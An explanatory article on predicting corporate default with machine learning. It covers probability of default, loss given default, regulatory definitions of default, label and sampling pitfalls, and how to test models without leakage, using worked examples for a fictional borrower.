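# Predicting corporate default and bankruptcy with machine learning: methods, reliability and rules for lending

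## What lenders predict and how they use the estimate

Corporate default prediction means estimating how likely a company is to fail to repay its debts. Banks do this before they lend and throughout the loan. They use the company's accounts, its payment record and, if it has one, its share price. Many now use machine learning, meaning statistical models fitted to the histories of earlier borrowers. Formal study goes back to at least 1932, when FitzPatrick compared 20 failed firms with 20 survivors of similar size and industry.

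Default is failure to meet a debt obligation, as a lender or a rule defines it; a payment 90 days overdue is a common trigger. Bankruptcy is a formal legal insolvency procedure, which is narrower than default and often comes later. Financial distress is serious financial weakness that precedes default or stops short of it, and each study defines it differently. A company can also close without any of these. ZEW's *A Significant Rise in Firm Closures* reports that more and more owners in Germany are retiring without finding a successor and closing businesses that would otherwise be viable, some of them with good credit ratings. If a model counted every closure as a failure, its predictions would partly reflect the owner's age.

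Lenders want an estimate of the probability of default (PD), the chance that a borrower defaults within a stated period. This period, called the horizon, is usually one year. Loss given default (LGD) is the share of the amount owed that the lender loses if the borrower defaults, after the lender has sold any collateral and recovered what it can. The base rate is the share of all firms in the population that fail within the horizon.

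### Expected loss

PD and LGD combine by multiplication:

expected loss = PD × LGD × amount owed

The example firm is a fictional company with total assets of 100 million, total liabilities of 70 million, yearly sales of 110 million and an operating profit of 6 million. A bank lends it 10 million and assumes an LGD of 45%. If the PD is 1%, the expected loss is 0.01 × 0.45 × 10 million = 45,000, or 0.45% of the loan a year. A PD of 2% doubles the expected loss to 90,000, or 0.90%.

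The expected loss of 45,000 is an average across many loans like this one. On this loan alone, the bank will lose either nothing or about 4.5 million. Of 1,000 such loans with a PD of 1%, about ten default in a year and cost the bank 4.5 million each. The total loss is about 45 million on 10 billion lent, or 45,000 per loan.

A given percentage error in LGD changes the product of PD and LGD as much as the same percentage error in PD. The European Banking Authority (EBA), the EU agency that writes detailed rules for banks, publishes the averages that banks report from their own models. In the EBA's *Credit Risk Parameters* (2026), the weighted average LGD on corporate lending was 34.40% for borrowers in France and 34.19% for borrowers in Germany. With an LGD of 34%, the expected loss on the loan with a PD of 2% is 0.68% a year instead of 0.90%.

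### Four uses of a PD, and who else wants one

Every bank that lends to a company makes its own estimate of the company's probability of default (PD). According to *Headwind or tailwind?* (Buchetti, Eufinger and colleagues, 2026), euro-area banks use their one-year PD estimates in decisions on new loans, monitoring, credit limits, pricing and provisions, and some also use them to calculate required capital.

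Lenders first use the probability of default (PD) to decide whether to lend and how much. A bank may refuse any applicant whose PD is above a cut-off and lend smaller amounts to those just below it. If the PD rises during the life of the loan, the bank may contact the borrower or reduce an unused credit line.

The second use is pricing. The interest rate has to cover expected loss as well as the bank's funding and running costs. Borrowers who default don't pay the extra interest for expected loss in full, so the break-even addition is a little larger than the expected loss. If they pay none of it, the addition is PD × LGD ÷ (1 − PD). With an LGD of 45%, this is 0.455% for a PD of 1% and 0.918% for a PD of 2%.

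Provisions are amounts a bank deducts from profit in advance for loans that may go bad. Under IFRS 9, the international accounting standard for loans, a bank books one year of expected loss on a healthy loan and switches to expected loss over the loan's remaining life once credit risk has risen significantly. The switch can raise the provision more than the change in PD that triggers it. Suppose the example firm's loan has five years to run and its PD rises from 1% to 2% a year. The chance of default within five years is then 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 9.6%. If the bank judges the rise significant, its provision goes from 45,000 to roughly 432,000, ignoring discounting and repayments.

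Capital is the shareholders' money that absorbs losses worse than expected. With a supervisor's approval, a bank may derive part of its capital requirement from its own PDs (an internal model) instead of from weights that the rules prescribe (a standardised approach). In June 2024, the euro area's largest banks, which the European Central Bank (ECB) supervises directly, used internal models for about 60% of their risk-weighted credit exposure and standardised approaches for the rest (ECB, 2025). Riskier loans count for more in risk-weighted exposure, so 60% is not the share of loans by value, and the figure includes lending to households as well as to companies. Credit risk made up about 83% of these banks' total risk-weighted exposure, so a systematic error in PDs would affect the capital of the whole bank.

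Suppliers, credit insurers, bond investors and auditors also use default estimates. A supplier that ships goods and waits 60 days for payment is a lender, usually an unsecured one, and an insurer that covers the supplier against non-payment is exposed to the same risk. Investors in corporate bonds need to know whether the yield compensates them for the risk. Auditors have to judge whether a company can keep operating over roughly the next year and report any serious doubt. These outsiders normally have less information than the company's own bank, which can watch money enter and leave the company's account.

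### How rare failure is

In England and Wales, one company in 204 (49.0 per 10,000) entered insolvency in the 12 months to 31 October 2026, down from 53.4 per 10,000 a year earlier, according to official statistics reported in *Company insolvencies fall to 1,757 in October as administrations jump 28%* (Wraight, 2026). The rate in Northern Ireland was lower, at 40.3 per 10,000.

German courts registered 24,064 corporate insolvency filings in 2025, or 69 per 10,000 businesses, according to osna.fm's *German Courts Register Ten‑Year High in Corporate Insolvencies, Up 10.3% in 2025*. Rates varied widely by industry, reaching 133 per 10,000 in transport and storage, 108 in hospitality and 104 in construction. *Unternehmensinsolvenzen im Juli 2026* (2026), a release from the German statistical office Destatis, reports 2,373 filings for July, 8.0% more than a year earlier. Many of those firms had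 filed almost three months before, because a case enters the German statistics only after the court's first decision.

These rates depend heavily on the denominator. For England and Wales in 2025, the Insolvency Service's *Company Insolvency Statistics December 2025* gives 52.5 insolvencies per 10,000 registered companies, while its *Commentary business insolvency demography 2015 to 2025* gives 116 per 10,000 businesses. The second publication counts a business that owns several registered companies only once, and treats it as insolvent if at least one of those companies is. A lender that took the first figure as its base rate when its customers resembled the second population would start with an estimate less than half as high as it should be. The denominator also affects comparisons over time. The company rate peaked at 113.1 per 10,000 in the 2008–09 recession. Insolvencies were about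 as numerous in 2024 and 2025 as in 2008 and 2009, but the rate was less than half that peak because the number of registered companies had more than doubled.

Buchetti and colleagues used a wider definition of failure, which counted companies with arrears or payments more than 90 days overdue in the following year. They studied unlisted companies with bank loans in Germany, France, Italy and Spain. The base rate was 8.2%, more than ten times the German insolvency rate. The populations differ as well as the definitions, so the ratio is only a rough guide to the number of late payers per insolvent firm.

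Companies also fail in clusters. Wraight notes that more than 250 connected real-estate companies in England and Wales entered administration, a formal insolvency procedure, between March and August 2026. Each company counts as a separate failure in the statistics, but for a lender to the group they are closer to a single, very large failure.

Because so few businesses fail, a prediction can be highly accurate and still be useless to a lender. Predicting survival for every German business in 2025 would have been correct in 99.3% of cases, but it would not have helped a lender tell risky borrowers from safe ones.

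### Ranking firms and getting the level right

A model can have good discrimination but poor calibration, or the reverse. Discrimination is its ability to rank firms that will fail as riskier than firms that will not. The usual measure is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen failing firm has a riskier score than a randomly chosen survivor. Calibration is how closely the predicted probabilities match the rates at which firms actually fail.

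For example, a lender might have 2,000 borrowers, split equally into a safer and a riskier group. If 5 of the safer firms (0.5%) and 35 of the riskier firms (3.5%) default during the year, the base rate is 2%. One model gives the safer firms a PD of 1% and the riskier firms 7%. It separates the groups as well as a correct model would, but its PDs are double the actual default rates. Another model gives every firm a PD of 2%, which matches the base rate but doesn't distinguish safer borrowers from riskier ones.

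Some decisions need only a correct ranking of borrowers. If a bank has staff to review only its 50 riskiest borrowers, doubling every PD would not change which ones it reviews. The same holds if it has a fixed sum to lend and wants to give it to the safest applicants. Pricing, provisions and capital require accurate PDs because each calculation multiplies the PD by an amount of money. With the first model, the bank would set aside twice the expected loss. If the bank approves loans up to the PD at which lending stops being profitable, PDs must be accurate at least near that cut-off.

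The level is also harder to check. Among banks that report their own estimates to the EBA, a quarter put the average PD of their French corporate borrowers at 0.38% or less in early 2026, and another quarter at 2.21% or more. Banks serve different customers, so much of that gap may reflect real differences in risk. But when the EBA (2026) compared banks' PDs with default rates over ten years, the default rates explained only part of the differences between the PDs.

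Buchetti and colleagues met the same difficulty when they tracked how banks revised PDs after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, as public attention to AI grew. For each standard deviation of extra attention, banks cut the PDs of firms in the industries most exposed to AI by about 5% relative to other borrowers (a PD of 2.00% would become 1.90%). Within highly exposed markets, the market leader's PD rose by about 8% relative to that of the smallest competitor. Repayment records already give some support to this second change, since the leaders' advantage in avoiding late payment shrank over the following year, though the researchers cannot say whether the banks foresaw this or were reacting to early signs. They could not yet validate the industry-wide cut, or tell which lenders were right when banks specialising in an industry disagreed with other banks about the same borrower. The level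 of PDs is harder to judge than the differences between firms in the same year, because comparing those firms removes much of the effect of the economy.

### The cost of each mistake

A lender can err by lending to a firm that fails or by refusing one that would have repaid, and the first error costs far more per case. If the bank earns 1.5% a year on the example firm's loan after funding and running costs but before credit losses, it gives up 150,000 by refusing the loan when the firm is sound. It loses 4.5 million, 30 times as much, if it lends and the firm defaults.

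The ratio fixes the cut-off. Lending pays as long as the chance of repayment times the margin exceeds PD times LGD, and the two sides are equal when

PD = margin ÷ (margin + LGD) = 1.5 ÷ 46.5 ≈ 3.2%

With a PD of 2%, the loan earns 0.98 × 150,000 − 0.02 × 4.5 million = 57,000 on average, but with a PD of 4% it loses 36,000. The level of the estimates therefore matters, because a model that doubled every PD would lead the bank to reject profitable loans like the first one.

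Even with a 30-to-1 ratio, a bank can lose money by refusing too many applicants, because sound firms vastly outnumber failing ones. Suppose 10,000 firms apply and 100 of them will default. The 1,000 that a model rates riskiest include 60 of the 100. By refusing all 1,000, the bank avoids losses of 270 million and gives up 141 million of income from the 940 sound firms, a net gain of 129 million. If it also refuses the next 1,000, it catches another 20 failures, which avoids 90 million of losses but gives up 147 million of income. The default rate in this second group is 2%, below the cut-off, so the bank would have done better to lend to those firms.

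These sums ignore the cost of capital and a refused firm's own losses, and other creditors face quite different ones. A supplier that sells goods for 100 that cost it 80 to make gains 20 if the customer pays and loses 80 if the customer pays nothing, so it breaks even at a 20% chance of default before the invoice falls due. A firm that is too risky for any bank at a margin of 1.5% may therefore still be worth supplying, and two creditors can reach opposite decisions from the same PD without either being mistaken. Lenders also get a biased view of their errors, because their accounts show the losses from failures they missed but not the income they lost by refusing sound firms, which take their business elsewhere.

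### Learning from labelled examples

A fixed formula is a rule that someone writes down in advance, such as "refuse any company whose total liabilities exceed 80% of its total assets". The example firm, at 70%, would pass. A machine-learning model gets its rule from labelled examples. Each example describes one firm at one date, using facts a lender could have known then, and its label records whether the firm defaulted within the following year. During training, an algorithm predicts the outcomes of these past cases, measures how far its predictions are from the labels, and adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the error, usually repeating the process many times. The analyst then applies the finished model to firms whose outcomes nobody knows yet. The model might rate a firm with liabilities of 70% and thin profits as riskier than one with liabilities of 85% and steady profits,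 even though nobody wrote that rule. Several well-known formulas also began as statistical fits to past failures, but they then stayed unchanged for decades, whereas a lender can train a model on its own borrowers and retrain it when they change.

A model's accuracy depends on its examples of failure, which are scarce. At Germany's 2025 insolvency rate, 50,000 yearly company records would contain only about 345 failures from which the model could learn what distinguishes failing firms. At the 8.2% rate for late payment, the same number of records would contain about 4,100 cases. Training on those cases would give the model far more examples, but it would then predict late payment, which many firms survive.

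## Defining failure and assembling the data

Before collecting data, a model's builder has to choose which event to predict. A bank that wants to use its estimates to calculate required capital has little choice, because the Basel framework, the international standard for bank regulation, prescribes a definition of default. Researchers outside banks have more choice and mostly decide based on what they can observe.

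### Default in the rules

Under the Basel text published by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS, 2022), a company defaults when it is more than 90 days late on a material debt to the banking group. It also defaults when the bank considers it unlikely to pay in full without steps such as seizing collateral, even if every payment is up to date. Bankruptcy is one such sign that a company is unlikely to pay. Others include a provision for a marked decline in credit quality, a sale of the loan at a material loss, and a restructuring that reduces what the company owes. A company that defaults on one loan is considered in default on everything it owes the group.

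Article 178 of the EU's Capital Requirements Regulation defines default in almost the same words. An older version let supervisors replace the 90-day threshold with 180 days for some loans, including small-business loans secured on commercial property. The EU has since removed that option, so a long loan history may mix two definitions of default.

In the euro area, a company's late payments are material if they exceed both €500 and 1% of what it owes the bank. On the example firm's loan of 10 million, the 1% threshold is 100,000. If the firm is 60,000 behind, the 90-day count has not begun.

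A restructuring has its own 1% test. The bank compares the present value of the payments before and after the change, discounted at the loan's original interest rate, and a fall of more than 1% means default. Regulation Tomorrow's *EBA publishes official translation of amended guidelines* (2026) reports that the EBA kept this threshold in the guidelines that took effect on 19 October 2026. Suppose the example firm is in difficulty and must repay 10 million plus 5% interest in a year. If the bank cuts the rate to 4.5%, the present value falls by about 0.5% and the firm passes the test, though other signs could still put it in default. If the bank instead lets the firm pay the 10.5 million one year late without extra interest, the present value falls by 4.8%, which puts the firm in default even though it has not missed a payment.

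### How the label changes the count and the date

Researchers without access to bank records usually define failure as bankruptcy, because bankruptcy data are easier to get. Others use a wide range of labels. *Modelling financial distress and bankruptcy of companies* lists several, including a five-step scale from 1987 that runs from financial stability through dividend cuts, loan default and court protection to liquidation. Other studies in the list count a company as failed if a stock exchange removes its shares for poor performance.

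Many defaults never reach a court. Maalot's *Default, Transition, and Recovery* (2025), the annual default study of the rating agency S&P, counts 145 corporate defaults worldwide in 2024. Nearly 60% were distressed exchanges, in which creditors accept new terms worth less than they were originally promised. A bankruptcy label would exclude these defaults unless the company also went to court. Smaller companies can also settle with creditors out of court. In Nigam's study of 386 distressed French companies, drawn from the files of five banks' recovery units, default led either to private renegotiation or to a formal procedure.

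The choice of label also changes the recorded date of failure. Suppose the example firm misses a payment of 300,000 on 1 March 2025 and never catches up. It defaults on 31 May, when the payment is 91 days late, and a court opens insolvency proceedings on 10 February 2026. If a lender scored the firm on 31 December 2024 with a one-year horizon, the record counts as a failure under a default label but as a survivor under a bankruptcy label, because the proceedings opened after the horizon ended.

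Bankruptcies and loan defaults can also diverge across whole economies. Bednarek, Coulier and colleagues (2026), in *Rising bankruptcies, resilient loan books*, found that euro-area bankruptcies had risen above their pre-pandemic level while the share of corporate loans that banks class as non-performing stayed close to its historical low. Small firms account for much of the rise in bankruptcies, but small and medium-sized firms receive only about 27% of corporate lending, so some failing firms probably owe banks little. The non-performing share also somewhat understates defaults, because it falls whenever a bank sells a bad loan.

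Data from the pandemic years need particular care because payment holidays and state guarantees kept many weak companies out of both default and bankruptcy. Bednarek and colleagues found that the usual link between weak company finances and rising bad-loan ratios broke down in 2020 and 2021. A model trained mainly on those years would underestimate the risk that weak finances pose. Basel rules require at least five years of history with a representative mix of good and bad years, but a bank could meet the five-year minimum without having such a mix.

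### Labels made from ratios

Some researchers have no record of payments or court cases, so they derive the failure label from company accounts, as in a study of pretrained models on central European companies. This becomes circular if the ratios that define failure are also inputs, because the model then partly learns the definition itself.

Hazak and Mannasoo followed 400,000 EU companies and used two definitions of failure: bankruptcy and negative equity, which means that liabilities exceed assets. They found that high leverage strongly predicted failure. This is an empirical finding when failure means bankruptcy, but much of it is arithmetic when failure means negative equity, because highly leveraged firms have less equity to lose. The example firm, with assets of 100 million and liabilities of 70 million, would have to lose more than 30 million to count as failed. A firm with the same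 assets and liabilities of 98 million would have to lose only a little over 2 million.

A label that spans two years can be a worse target for prediction. Bednarek and colleagues call a company non-viable if, for two consecutive years, its return on assets is negative, its earnings before interest, tax and depreciation are below 5% of its financial debt, and its fixed assets shrink. About 6% of the firms in their data meet all three conditions. They use the measure to describe weak firms, which is reasonable, but it would suit prediction poorly because a company with a positive return this year cannot be non-viable next year.

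Suppose 2,000 of 10,000 firms make a loss this year, and 600 of those are non-viable next year. A model that knows only which firms made a loss ranks each of the 600 above the 8,000 profitable firms and level with the other 1,400 loss-makers:

AUC = (8,000 + ½ × 1,400) ÷ 9,400 ≈ 0.93

If failure is defined by financial ratios that are also inputs, a model can look excellent without identifying which loss-making companies are in danger. Removing those ratios from the inputs helps only partly, because other ratios are correlated with them. It is safer to test the finished model against an independently recorded event, such as a missed payment.

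Banks' own default records can have a milder form of the problem, because an analyst may judge a company unlikely to pay after reading the same accounts that later feed the model. In the data of Bednarek and colleagues, a one-percentage-point fall in return on assets was associated with a 1.4-percentage-point rise in the chance that a bank reclassified the loan as non-performing that year. They take this as a sign that banks recognise trouble promptly, and the result holds when they use earlier accounts. But analysts mechanically applying ratio rules could produce a similar pattern. Model builders can check for this by recording what triggered each default and testing the model separately on defaults triggered by payments 90 days overdue.

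### Dating the accounts

A model may use only what a lender could have known on the day of scoring. Accounts describe a year that ends months before anyone outside the company sees them, so the builder must date them by publication, or by the day the bank received them if that was earlier. In the case of the example firm, the events might run as follows:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 September 2024 | The firm publishes its 2023 accounts, with an operating profit of 6 million |
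| 31 December 2024 | The 2024 financial year ends; the lender scores the firm |
| February 2025 | A large customer collapses, owing the firm 9 million |
| 31 May 2025 | The firm defaults |
| 30 September 2025 | The firm publishes its 2024 accounts, with an operating loss of 3 million |

On 31 December 2024 the lender had only the 2023 accounts. The loss of 3 million became public four months after the default, but an analyst who dates accounts by year-end treats it as known five months before the default, so it looks like a successful warning. The loss also reflects an event after year-end. Accounting rules generally treat a customer's collapse soon after year-end as evidence that its debt was already bad, so the firm wrote off the customer's 9 million debt in its 2024 accounts. A model trained on this figure learns from a consequence of the event that brought the firm down. It will test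 well but perform worse in use, when such figures do not yet exist.

The correct record pairs the profit of 6 million with a default within the year. This case is harder to predict, and the lender faced it in practice.

In *Bankruptcy Prediction from 10-K Narratives*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) count bankruptcies within one year of the day a US company files its annual report (10-K). This leaves a small gap. If a struggling company files one report, delays the next and goes bankrupt 14 months after the first, all its records are labelled as survivors because it filed no report in the year before the bankruptcy. A bank can avoid the gap by scoring all borrowers on fixed dates, using whatever accounts it holds, and including the age of those accounts as an input.

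Corrections to company accounts cause a similar leak of later information. When a company restates its figures, perhaps because the originals were falsified, many databases overwrite the old figures. Anyone building a model needs the figures as first published.

### Zmijewski's two sampling faults

Because failures are rare, early researchers often collected failed firms first and then picked a similar number of survivors. Altman's 1968 model used 33 of each. Zmijewski's *Methodological Issues Related to the Estimation of Financial Distress Prediction Models* (1984) analysed how a model is affected by this oversampling of failed firms and by the common practice of dropping firms with incomplete data.

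Oversampling failed firms makes the estimated PDs too high. A logistic model works with odds, the chance of failure divided by the chance of survival. If 0.7% of firms fail but half the sample consists of failures, the model multiplies every firm's odds by 0.993 ÷ 0.007, or about 142. A firm with a true PD of 2% has odds of 0.0204, which the model raises to 2.9, a PD of 74%. The firms' ranking doesn't change, since all their odds rise by the same factor, but the PDs are useless for pricing. Zmijewski used a probit model, which is similar to a logistic one, but in which oversampling can also distort the weights on the ratios. He compared ordinary estimates with estimates that weighted failed and surviving firms by their shares of the population. The ordinary estimates overstated the chance of failure, and the bias shrank as the sample's proportion of failed firms approached the population's.

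Dropping incomplete records, by contrast, tends to lower the failure rate in the sample, because companies in trouble often file late or stop filing. Suppose 100 of 10,000 firms fail, and complete accounts exist for 60 of the failures and 95% of the survivors. The complete records show 60 failures among 9,465 firms, a rate of 0.63% instead of 1%. Zmijewski tested for this by modelling a firm's chance of having complete data together with its chance of failing.

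He found that both faults caused clear bias, but in general neither changed the conclusions about which ratios mattered or the overall share of firms classified correctly. This gives some support for using the old matched studies to choose ratios. It gives less support for relying on their error rates, because the overall share can stay the same while the mix of missed failures and false alarms changes, and those two errors have very different costs.

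Skogsvik (2013) points out that valuing bonds and shares requires probabilities that hold for the whole population of firms, while researchers have mostly fitted their models to non-random samples. *On Unbalanced Sampling in Bankruptcy Prediction* (Gruszczyński, 2019) discusses how to obtain unbiased predictions from such samples, and Watson demonstrates ways to avoid matched pairs, using London-listed companies from 1981 to 1994. The simplest approach is to keep every surviving firm in the data, which modern computers can handle. A model builder who resamples must record the original proportions of failed and surviving firms so that the probabilities can be corrected later. The builder should also keep incomplete records and mark each missing item, since a missing item may itself be a warning.

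### Firms and applicants with no outcome

Some databases cover only companies that still exist, which creates survivorship bias. If a vendor sells ten years of accounts for today's companies, the firms that failed in those years are missing, and every weak firm in the file is one that recovered. The builder should ask for the list of companies as it stood on each past date.

Hazak and Mannasoo found that default risk is high when a company is young, then falls, and later rises again. Requiring three years of accounts would therefore exclude many young, risky firms and leave the model little basis for scoring start-ups. Firms that merge or leave the database during the year are also hard to classify, because nobody knows whether they would have failed. Counting them all as survivors probably understates risk, since a takeover can rescue a failing firm.

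A harder problem is that lenders don't know how many of the applicants they rejected would have defaulted. Suppose 1,000 firms with low debt apply to a bank, which accepts them all, and 10 default. Another 1,000 have high debt. The bank's analysts accept only the 200 with long-term customer contracts, but don't record the contracts in the database, and 3 of those firms default. The records show a default rate of 1.5% for firms with high debt, close to the 1% for firms with low debt. If 8% of the 800 rejected firms would have defaulted, the true rate among all high-debt applicants is (3 + 64) ÷ 1,000, or 6.7%. A bank using a model trained on these records would approve high-debt firms with or without contracts, because 1.5% is below the 3.2% cut-off at which the example loan breaks even. It would lose money on them, and could not have detected the problem from its own past data.

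More data on accepted firms would not show how rejected firms would have performed. Some lenders use a model to estimate this and then train on the estimates, but this mostly repeats the patterns already in the model. It is better to find out what happened to rejected firms that borrowed elsewhere, if a credit bureau or public register records it. However, firms that another bank accepted may have been safer than the other rejected firms.

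A bank can also approve a small random sample of applicants it would normally refuse, to observe outcomes it cannot get otherwise. With the margin of 1.5% and LGD of 45% used earlier, 100 loans of 1 million each to firms with a PD of 5% would cost the bank about 825,000 in a year.

Another option is a statistical correction that estimates each applicant's chance of approval and adjusts the default model accordingly. It is credible only if the data include something that affected approval but not default, such as whether a strict loan officer happened to receive the file. It also requires the rejected applications, which some lenders delete.

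### What the usual datasets can show

Researchers rarely get data from inside a bank. *Datasets for Advanced Bankruptcy Prediction* (Wang, Brorsson and Kräussl, 2024), a survey of 47 papers, identifies the scarcity of valid public data as a main bottleneck. The table compares some of the sources researchers use.

| Data | Size and period | Label and failure rate | What a lender cannot learn from it |
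|---|---|---|---|
| US listed firms, Zhang and colleagues | 40,475 firm-years, 2010–2021 | Bankruptcy within 365 days of the annual report: 0.32% | How unlisted borrowers behave; who misses payments |
| US listed firms, public set | 78,682 firm-years from 8,262 firms, 1999–2018 | Bankruptcy in the next fiscal year | The same, and how well a model does with accounts dated by publication |
| Polish public set | 43,405 records; failures from 2000–2012, survivors from 2007–2013 | Bankruptcy, over five horizons: 3.9% to 6.9% | The failure rate in any actual year |
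| Taiwanese public set | 6,819 listed firms, 1999–2009 | Stock-exchange definition: 3.2% | Whether a model still works in a later period |
| Euro-area loan register matched to accounts, Bednarek and colleagues | Loans from 2018–2024 | A bank reclassifies the loan as non-performing | How rejected applicants would have performed |

The 0.32% in the first row is the failure rate in Zhang and colleagues' sample, not among US listed firms in general. They kept only industries with a meaningful number of recorded bankruptcies, which raises the rate. Their source of bankruptcies covers mainly large public companies, so some small listed firms that failed may be counted as survivors, which would lower it.

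A more serious weakness of the Polish set is that its records of failed firms begin seven years before its records of survivors, so a model could separate the two groups partly by the economic conditions of the early 2000s. The set also contains 64 precalculated ratios instead of the original accounts, so a lender cannot recalculate them to match its own. The Taiwanese set is small, and holding back 30% of its firms for testing leaves about 66 failures to judge a model by. Good results on either set are therefore weak evidence that a model would work on a bank's borrowers.

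One Chinese dataset is far from a representative sample of companies. Its compilers took 1,000 companies that went bankrupt in 2018, all from one city, then added their shareholders, board members and connected firms to reach 13,489 companies. This selection guarantees a failure rate of at least 7.4%, so the dataset cannot give a base rate, though it may help researchers study how failure spreads between connected firms.

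Data covering every company in a country avoid most of these faults. Lindé used a panel of all incorporated Swedish businesses from 1990 to 2002, a period that includes a severe banking crisis, and found that company data helped to rank firms by risk, while the state of the economy explained changes in the overall level of risk. A two-year sample could not have separated those effects. But a national panel includes many companies that never ask for a bank loan, and it usually doesn't record loan terms or collateral.

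Credit registers come closest to what a lender needs because they record real loans and late payments. But few outsiders can use them, and matching them to company accounts drops some kinds of firms more than others. About half the observations in the accounts data that Bednarek and colleagues used for their viability measure come from Spain and Italy.

A bank may use outside data to estimate its PDs, but Basel requires it to adjust the data to its own definition of default and to show that the borrowers and lending standards behind the data are comparable with its own. None of the public datasets in the table would come close to being comparable for a bank that lends to small German manufacturers.

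## Deciding how the model will be tested

Before anyone builds a default model, the lender should decide which years of data to hold back for testing, which measure to report and which existing model to compare it with. A builder who makes these choices after seeing results can easily pick the combination that favours the new model, even without meaning to. It is safer to write the choices down first, set the test data aside, and use that data only once, on the finished model.

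### Sensitivity, specificity and the ROC curve

A lender turns PDs into decisions by picking a cut-off and flagging every firm with a PD above it. Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of failing firms that the lender flags. Specificity is the share of surviving firms that it leaves unflagged. Precision is the share of flagged firms that go on to fail.

A lower cut-off catches more failures but also flags more survivors. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows this trade-off by plotting sensitivity against the share of survivors flagged at every possible cut-off. The area under the curve (AUC) is the chance that a randomly chosen failing firm gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen survivor. In a small sample, one can therefore find the AUC by pairing every failing firm with every survivor and counting the share of pairs in which the failing firm scores higher.

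Suppose a model gives two failing firms PDs of 8% and 2%, and three survivors PDs of 3%, 2% and 1%. That makes six pairs of a failing firm and a survivor. The failing firm at 8% ranks as riskier than all three survivors, so it scores 3. The one at 2% ranks above one survivor, ties with another and ranks below the third, so it scores 1 + ½ + 0.

AUC = (3 + 1.5) ÷ 6 = 0.75

Some banks and researchers instead report the accuracy ratio, which is 2 × AUC − 1, or 0.5 here. Random ranking gives an accuracy ratio of 0 and an AUC of 0.5, while perfect ranking gives 1 on both. Engelmann, Hayden and Tasche show in *Measuring the Discriminative Power of Rating Systems* that the two measures contain the same information, so there is no reason to report both.

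The AUC covers every cut-off, including many that no lender would use. When Zhang and colleagues tested their models on later years, a model based on accounts had an AUC of 0.842, and adding a score based on the text of annual reports raised it to 0.888. In the same tests, the share of bankruptcies found in the tenth of firms ranked riskiest rose from 55% to 70%. A bank with staff to review only a tenth of its borrowers would care more about that share than about the AUC. The AUC also ignores the level of the PDs, which has to be tested separately, for example with the Brier score.

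### Precision when failure is rare

Suppose 100 of 10,000 firms fail within a year, and a model has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%.

| | Fail | Survive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 990 | 1,070 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 8,910 | 8,930 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The precision is 80 ÷ 1,070, or about 7.5%. More than nine in ten flagged firms survive, because the 10% of survivors that are flagged far outnumber all the failures.

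Accuracy, the share of all firms classified correctly, is (80 + 8,910) ÷ 10,000, or 89.9%, while calling every firm safe would be 99% accurate. *Bankruptcy prediction using disclosure text features* (2021) uses this "all safe" rule as the baseline a model has to beat. A reported accuracy of 95% is hard to interpret without the base rate.

Precision also changes with the base rate, even if sensitivity and specificity stay the same. At the 8.2% rate of late payment among euro-area borrowers, this model's precision would be about 42%. On a test set in which half the firms failed, it would be 89%. Researchers who balance their test data in this way can therefore report a much higher precision than lenders would get in practice.

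### A cut-off based on costs

The break-even PD, margin ÷ (margin + LGD), rises with the margin. With a margin of 2% and an LGD of 45%, it is

PD = 2 ÷ 47 ≈ 4.3%

A firm with a PD of 3.5% is therefore worth lending to at this margin, but not at the earlier 1.5% margin, where the cut-off was 3.2%.

The 1,070 flagged firms fail at a rate of 7.5%, so refusing them all saves the bank money on average, but the safest of them may have PDs below the break-even level of 4.3%. The bank should keep lowering its cut-off only while refusing another 1% of survivors catches at least another 4.4% of failures (99 survivors per failure × 2 ÷ 45), which corresponds to a slope of 4.4 on the ROC curve.

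Many classification programs use a cut-off of 50% by default, and *Bankruptcy prediction using disclosure text features* also uses it. For a lender, this cut-off would be right only if the margin were as large as the LGD. The test plan should therefore state the margin and LGD, so that the lender can compare models by the money they would save as well as by AUC.

### Which firms and years to hold back

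A random split assigns each yearly record to training or testing by chance. A split by firm keeps all of a company's records together in either the training or the test set. An out-of-time test uses records from a later period than any used to build the model. According to *Next-Year Bankruptcy Prediction from Textual Data* (2022), studies that use yearly records typically split them by date, but some split at random.

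Splitting the records at random usually makes the test too easy. Firms from the same year end up in both the training and test sets, so the model has already learned how bad that year was, which no lender knows in advance. Records from the same company also end up in both sets. If the label covers failure within three years, a failing company's last three records are all positive, and a flexible model can link the label to details that identify the company, such as its exact size. With a one-year horizon, the company's earlier records count as survivals, so recognising the company could make the prediction worse.

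*V4FinBench* (2026), a benchmark for bankruptcy models, splits its data by firm, so no firm appears in both the training and test sets. But the two sets can still come from the same years. An out-of-time test separates them by date but can include the same firms or loans in both. In the mortgage data examined in *Auditing Identity and Timing Signals in Operational Logs* (2026), 75% of loans had records on both sides of a cut by date. This overlap raised measured performance by 0.043 in one comparison and 0.064 in another. Leaving a time gap between training and testing reduced the advantage to 0.032.

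Overlap between the firms in the training and test data can be acceptable when a bank rescores its existing borrowers every year, because it has their earlier records. It has no such records for new applicants. It therefore makes sense to run the out-of-time test on all firms and report the results separately for firms absent from the training data. Stein, in *Benchmarking default prediction models*, similarly proposes validation that is robust to changes in the period and the mix of firms.

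Alanis, Chava and Shah repeat the out-of-time test year by year in *Benchmarking Machine Learning Models to Predict Corporate Bankruptcy* (2022). To predict 2015, for example, they would fit the models on data up to 2012 and choose the settings using data from 2013 and 2014. To predict 2016, they would move each of these periods forward by a year. The lender also has to allow time for outcomes to become known. If it scores firms on 31 December 2024 with a one-year horizon, it can train only on records from 31 December 2023 or earlier.

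Models differ in how much performance they lose when applied to later years. *DefaultGNN* (2026) reports tests of corporate default models trained on 2018 data and applied to each year from 2019 to 2023. XGBoost, a widely used program that adds up the predictions of many small decision trees, lost much of its performance as the gap between training and test years grew. In *A Functional Representation of Credit Behavior for Probability of Default Modeling* (Brunholm, Højgaard and colleagues, 2026), AUC fell by only about 0.01 between a test within 2017–2019 and one on 2021–2024. The borrowers in that study were customers of a Danish retail lender, with detailed account histories, so performance may well fall more for companies with only annual accounts.

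### How test results become inflated

Leakage means that the model receives information during training that it would not have when making a real prediction. It can come from dating accounts earlier than they became available or from mishandling the test data. *The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy* (2026) cites Kapoor and Narayanan's count of 294 papers with documented leakage across 17 fields. *Undersampling bankruptcy prediction* warns that many bankruptcy researchers process their data before splitting them into training and test sets.

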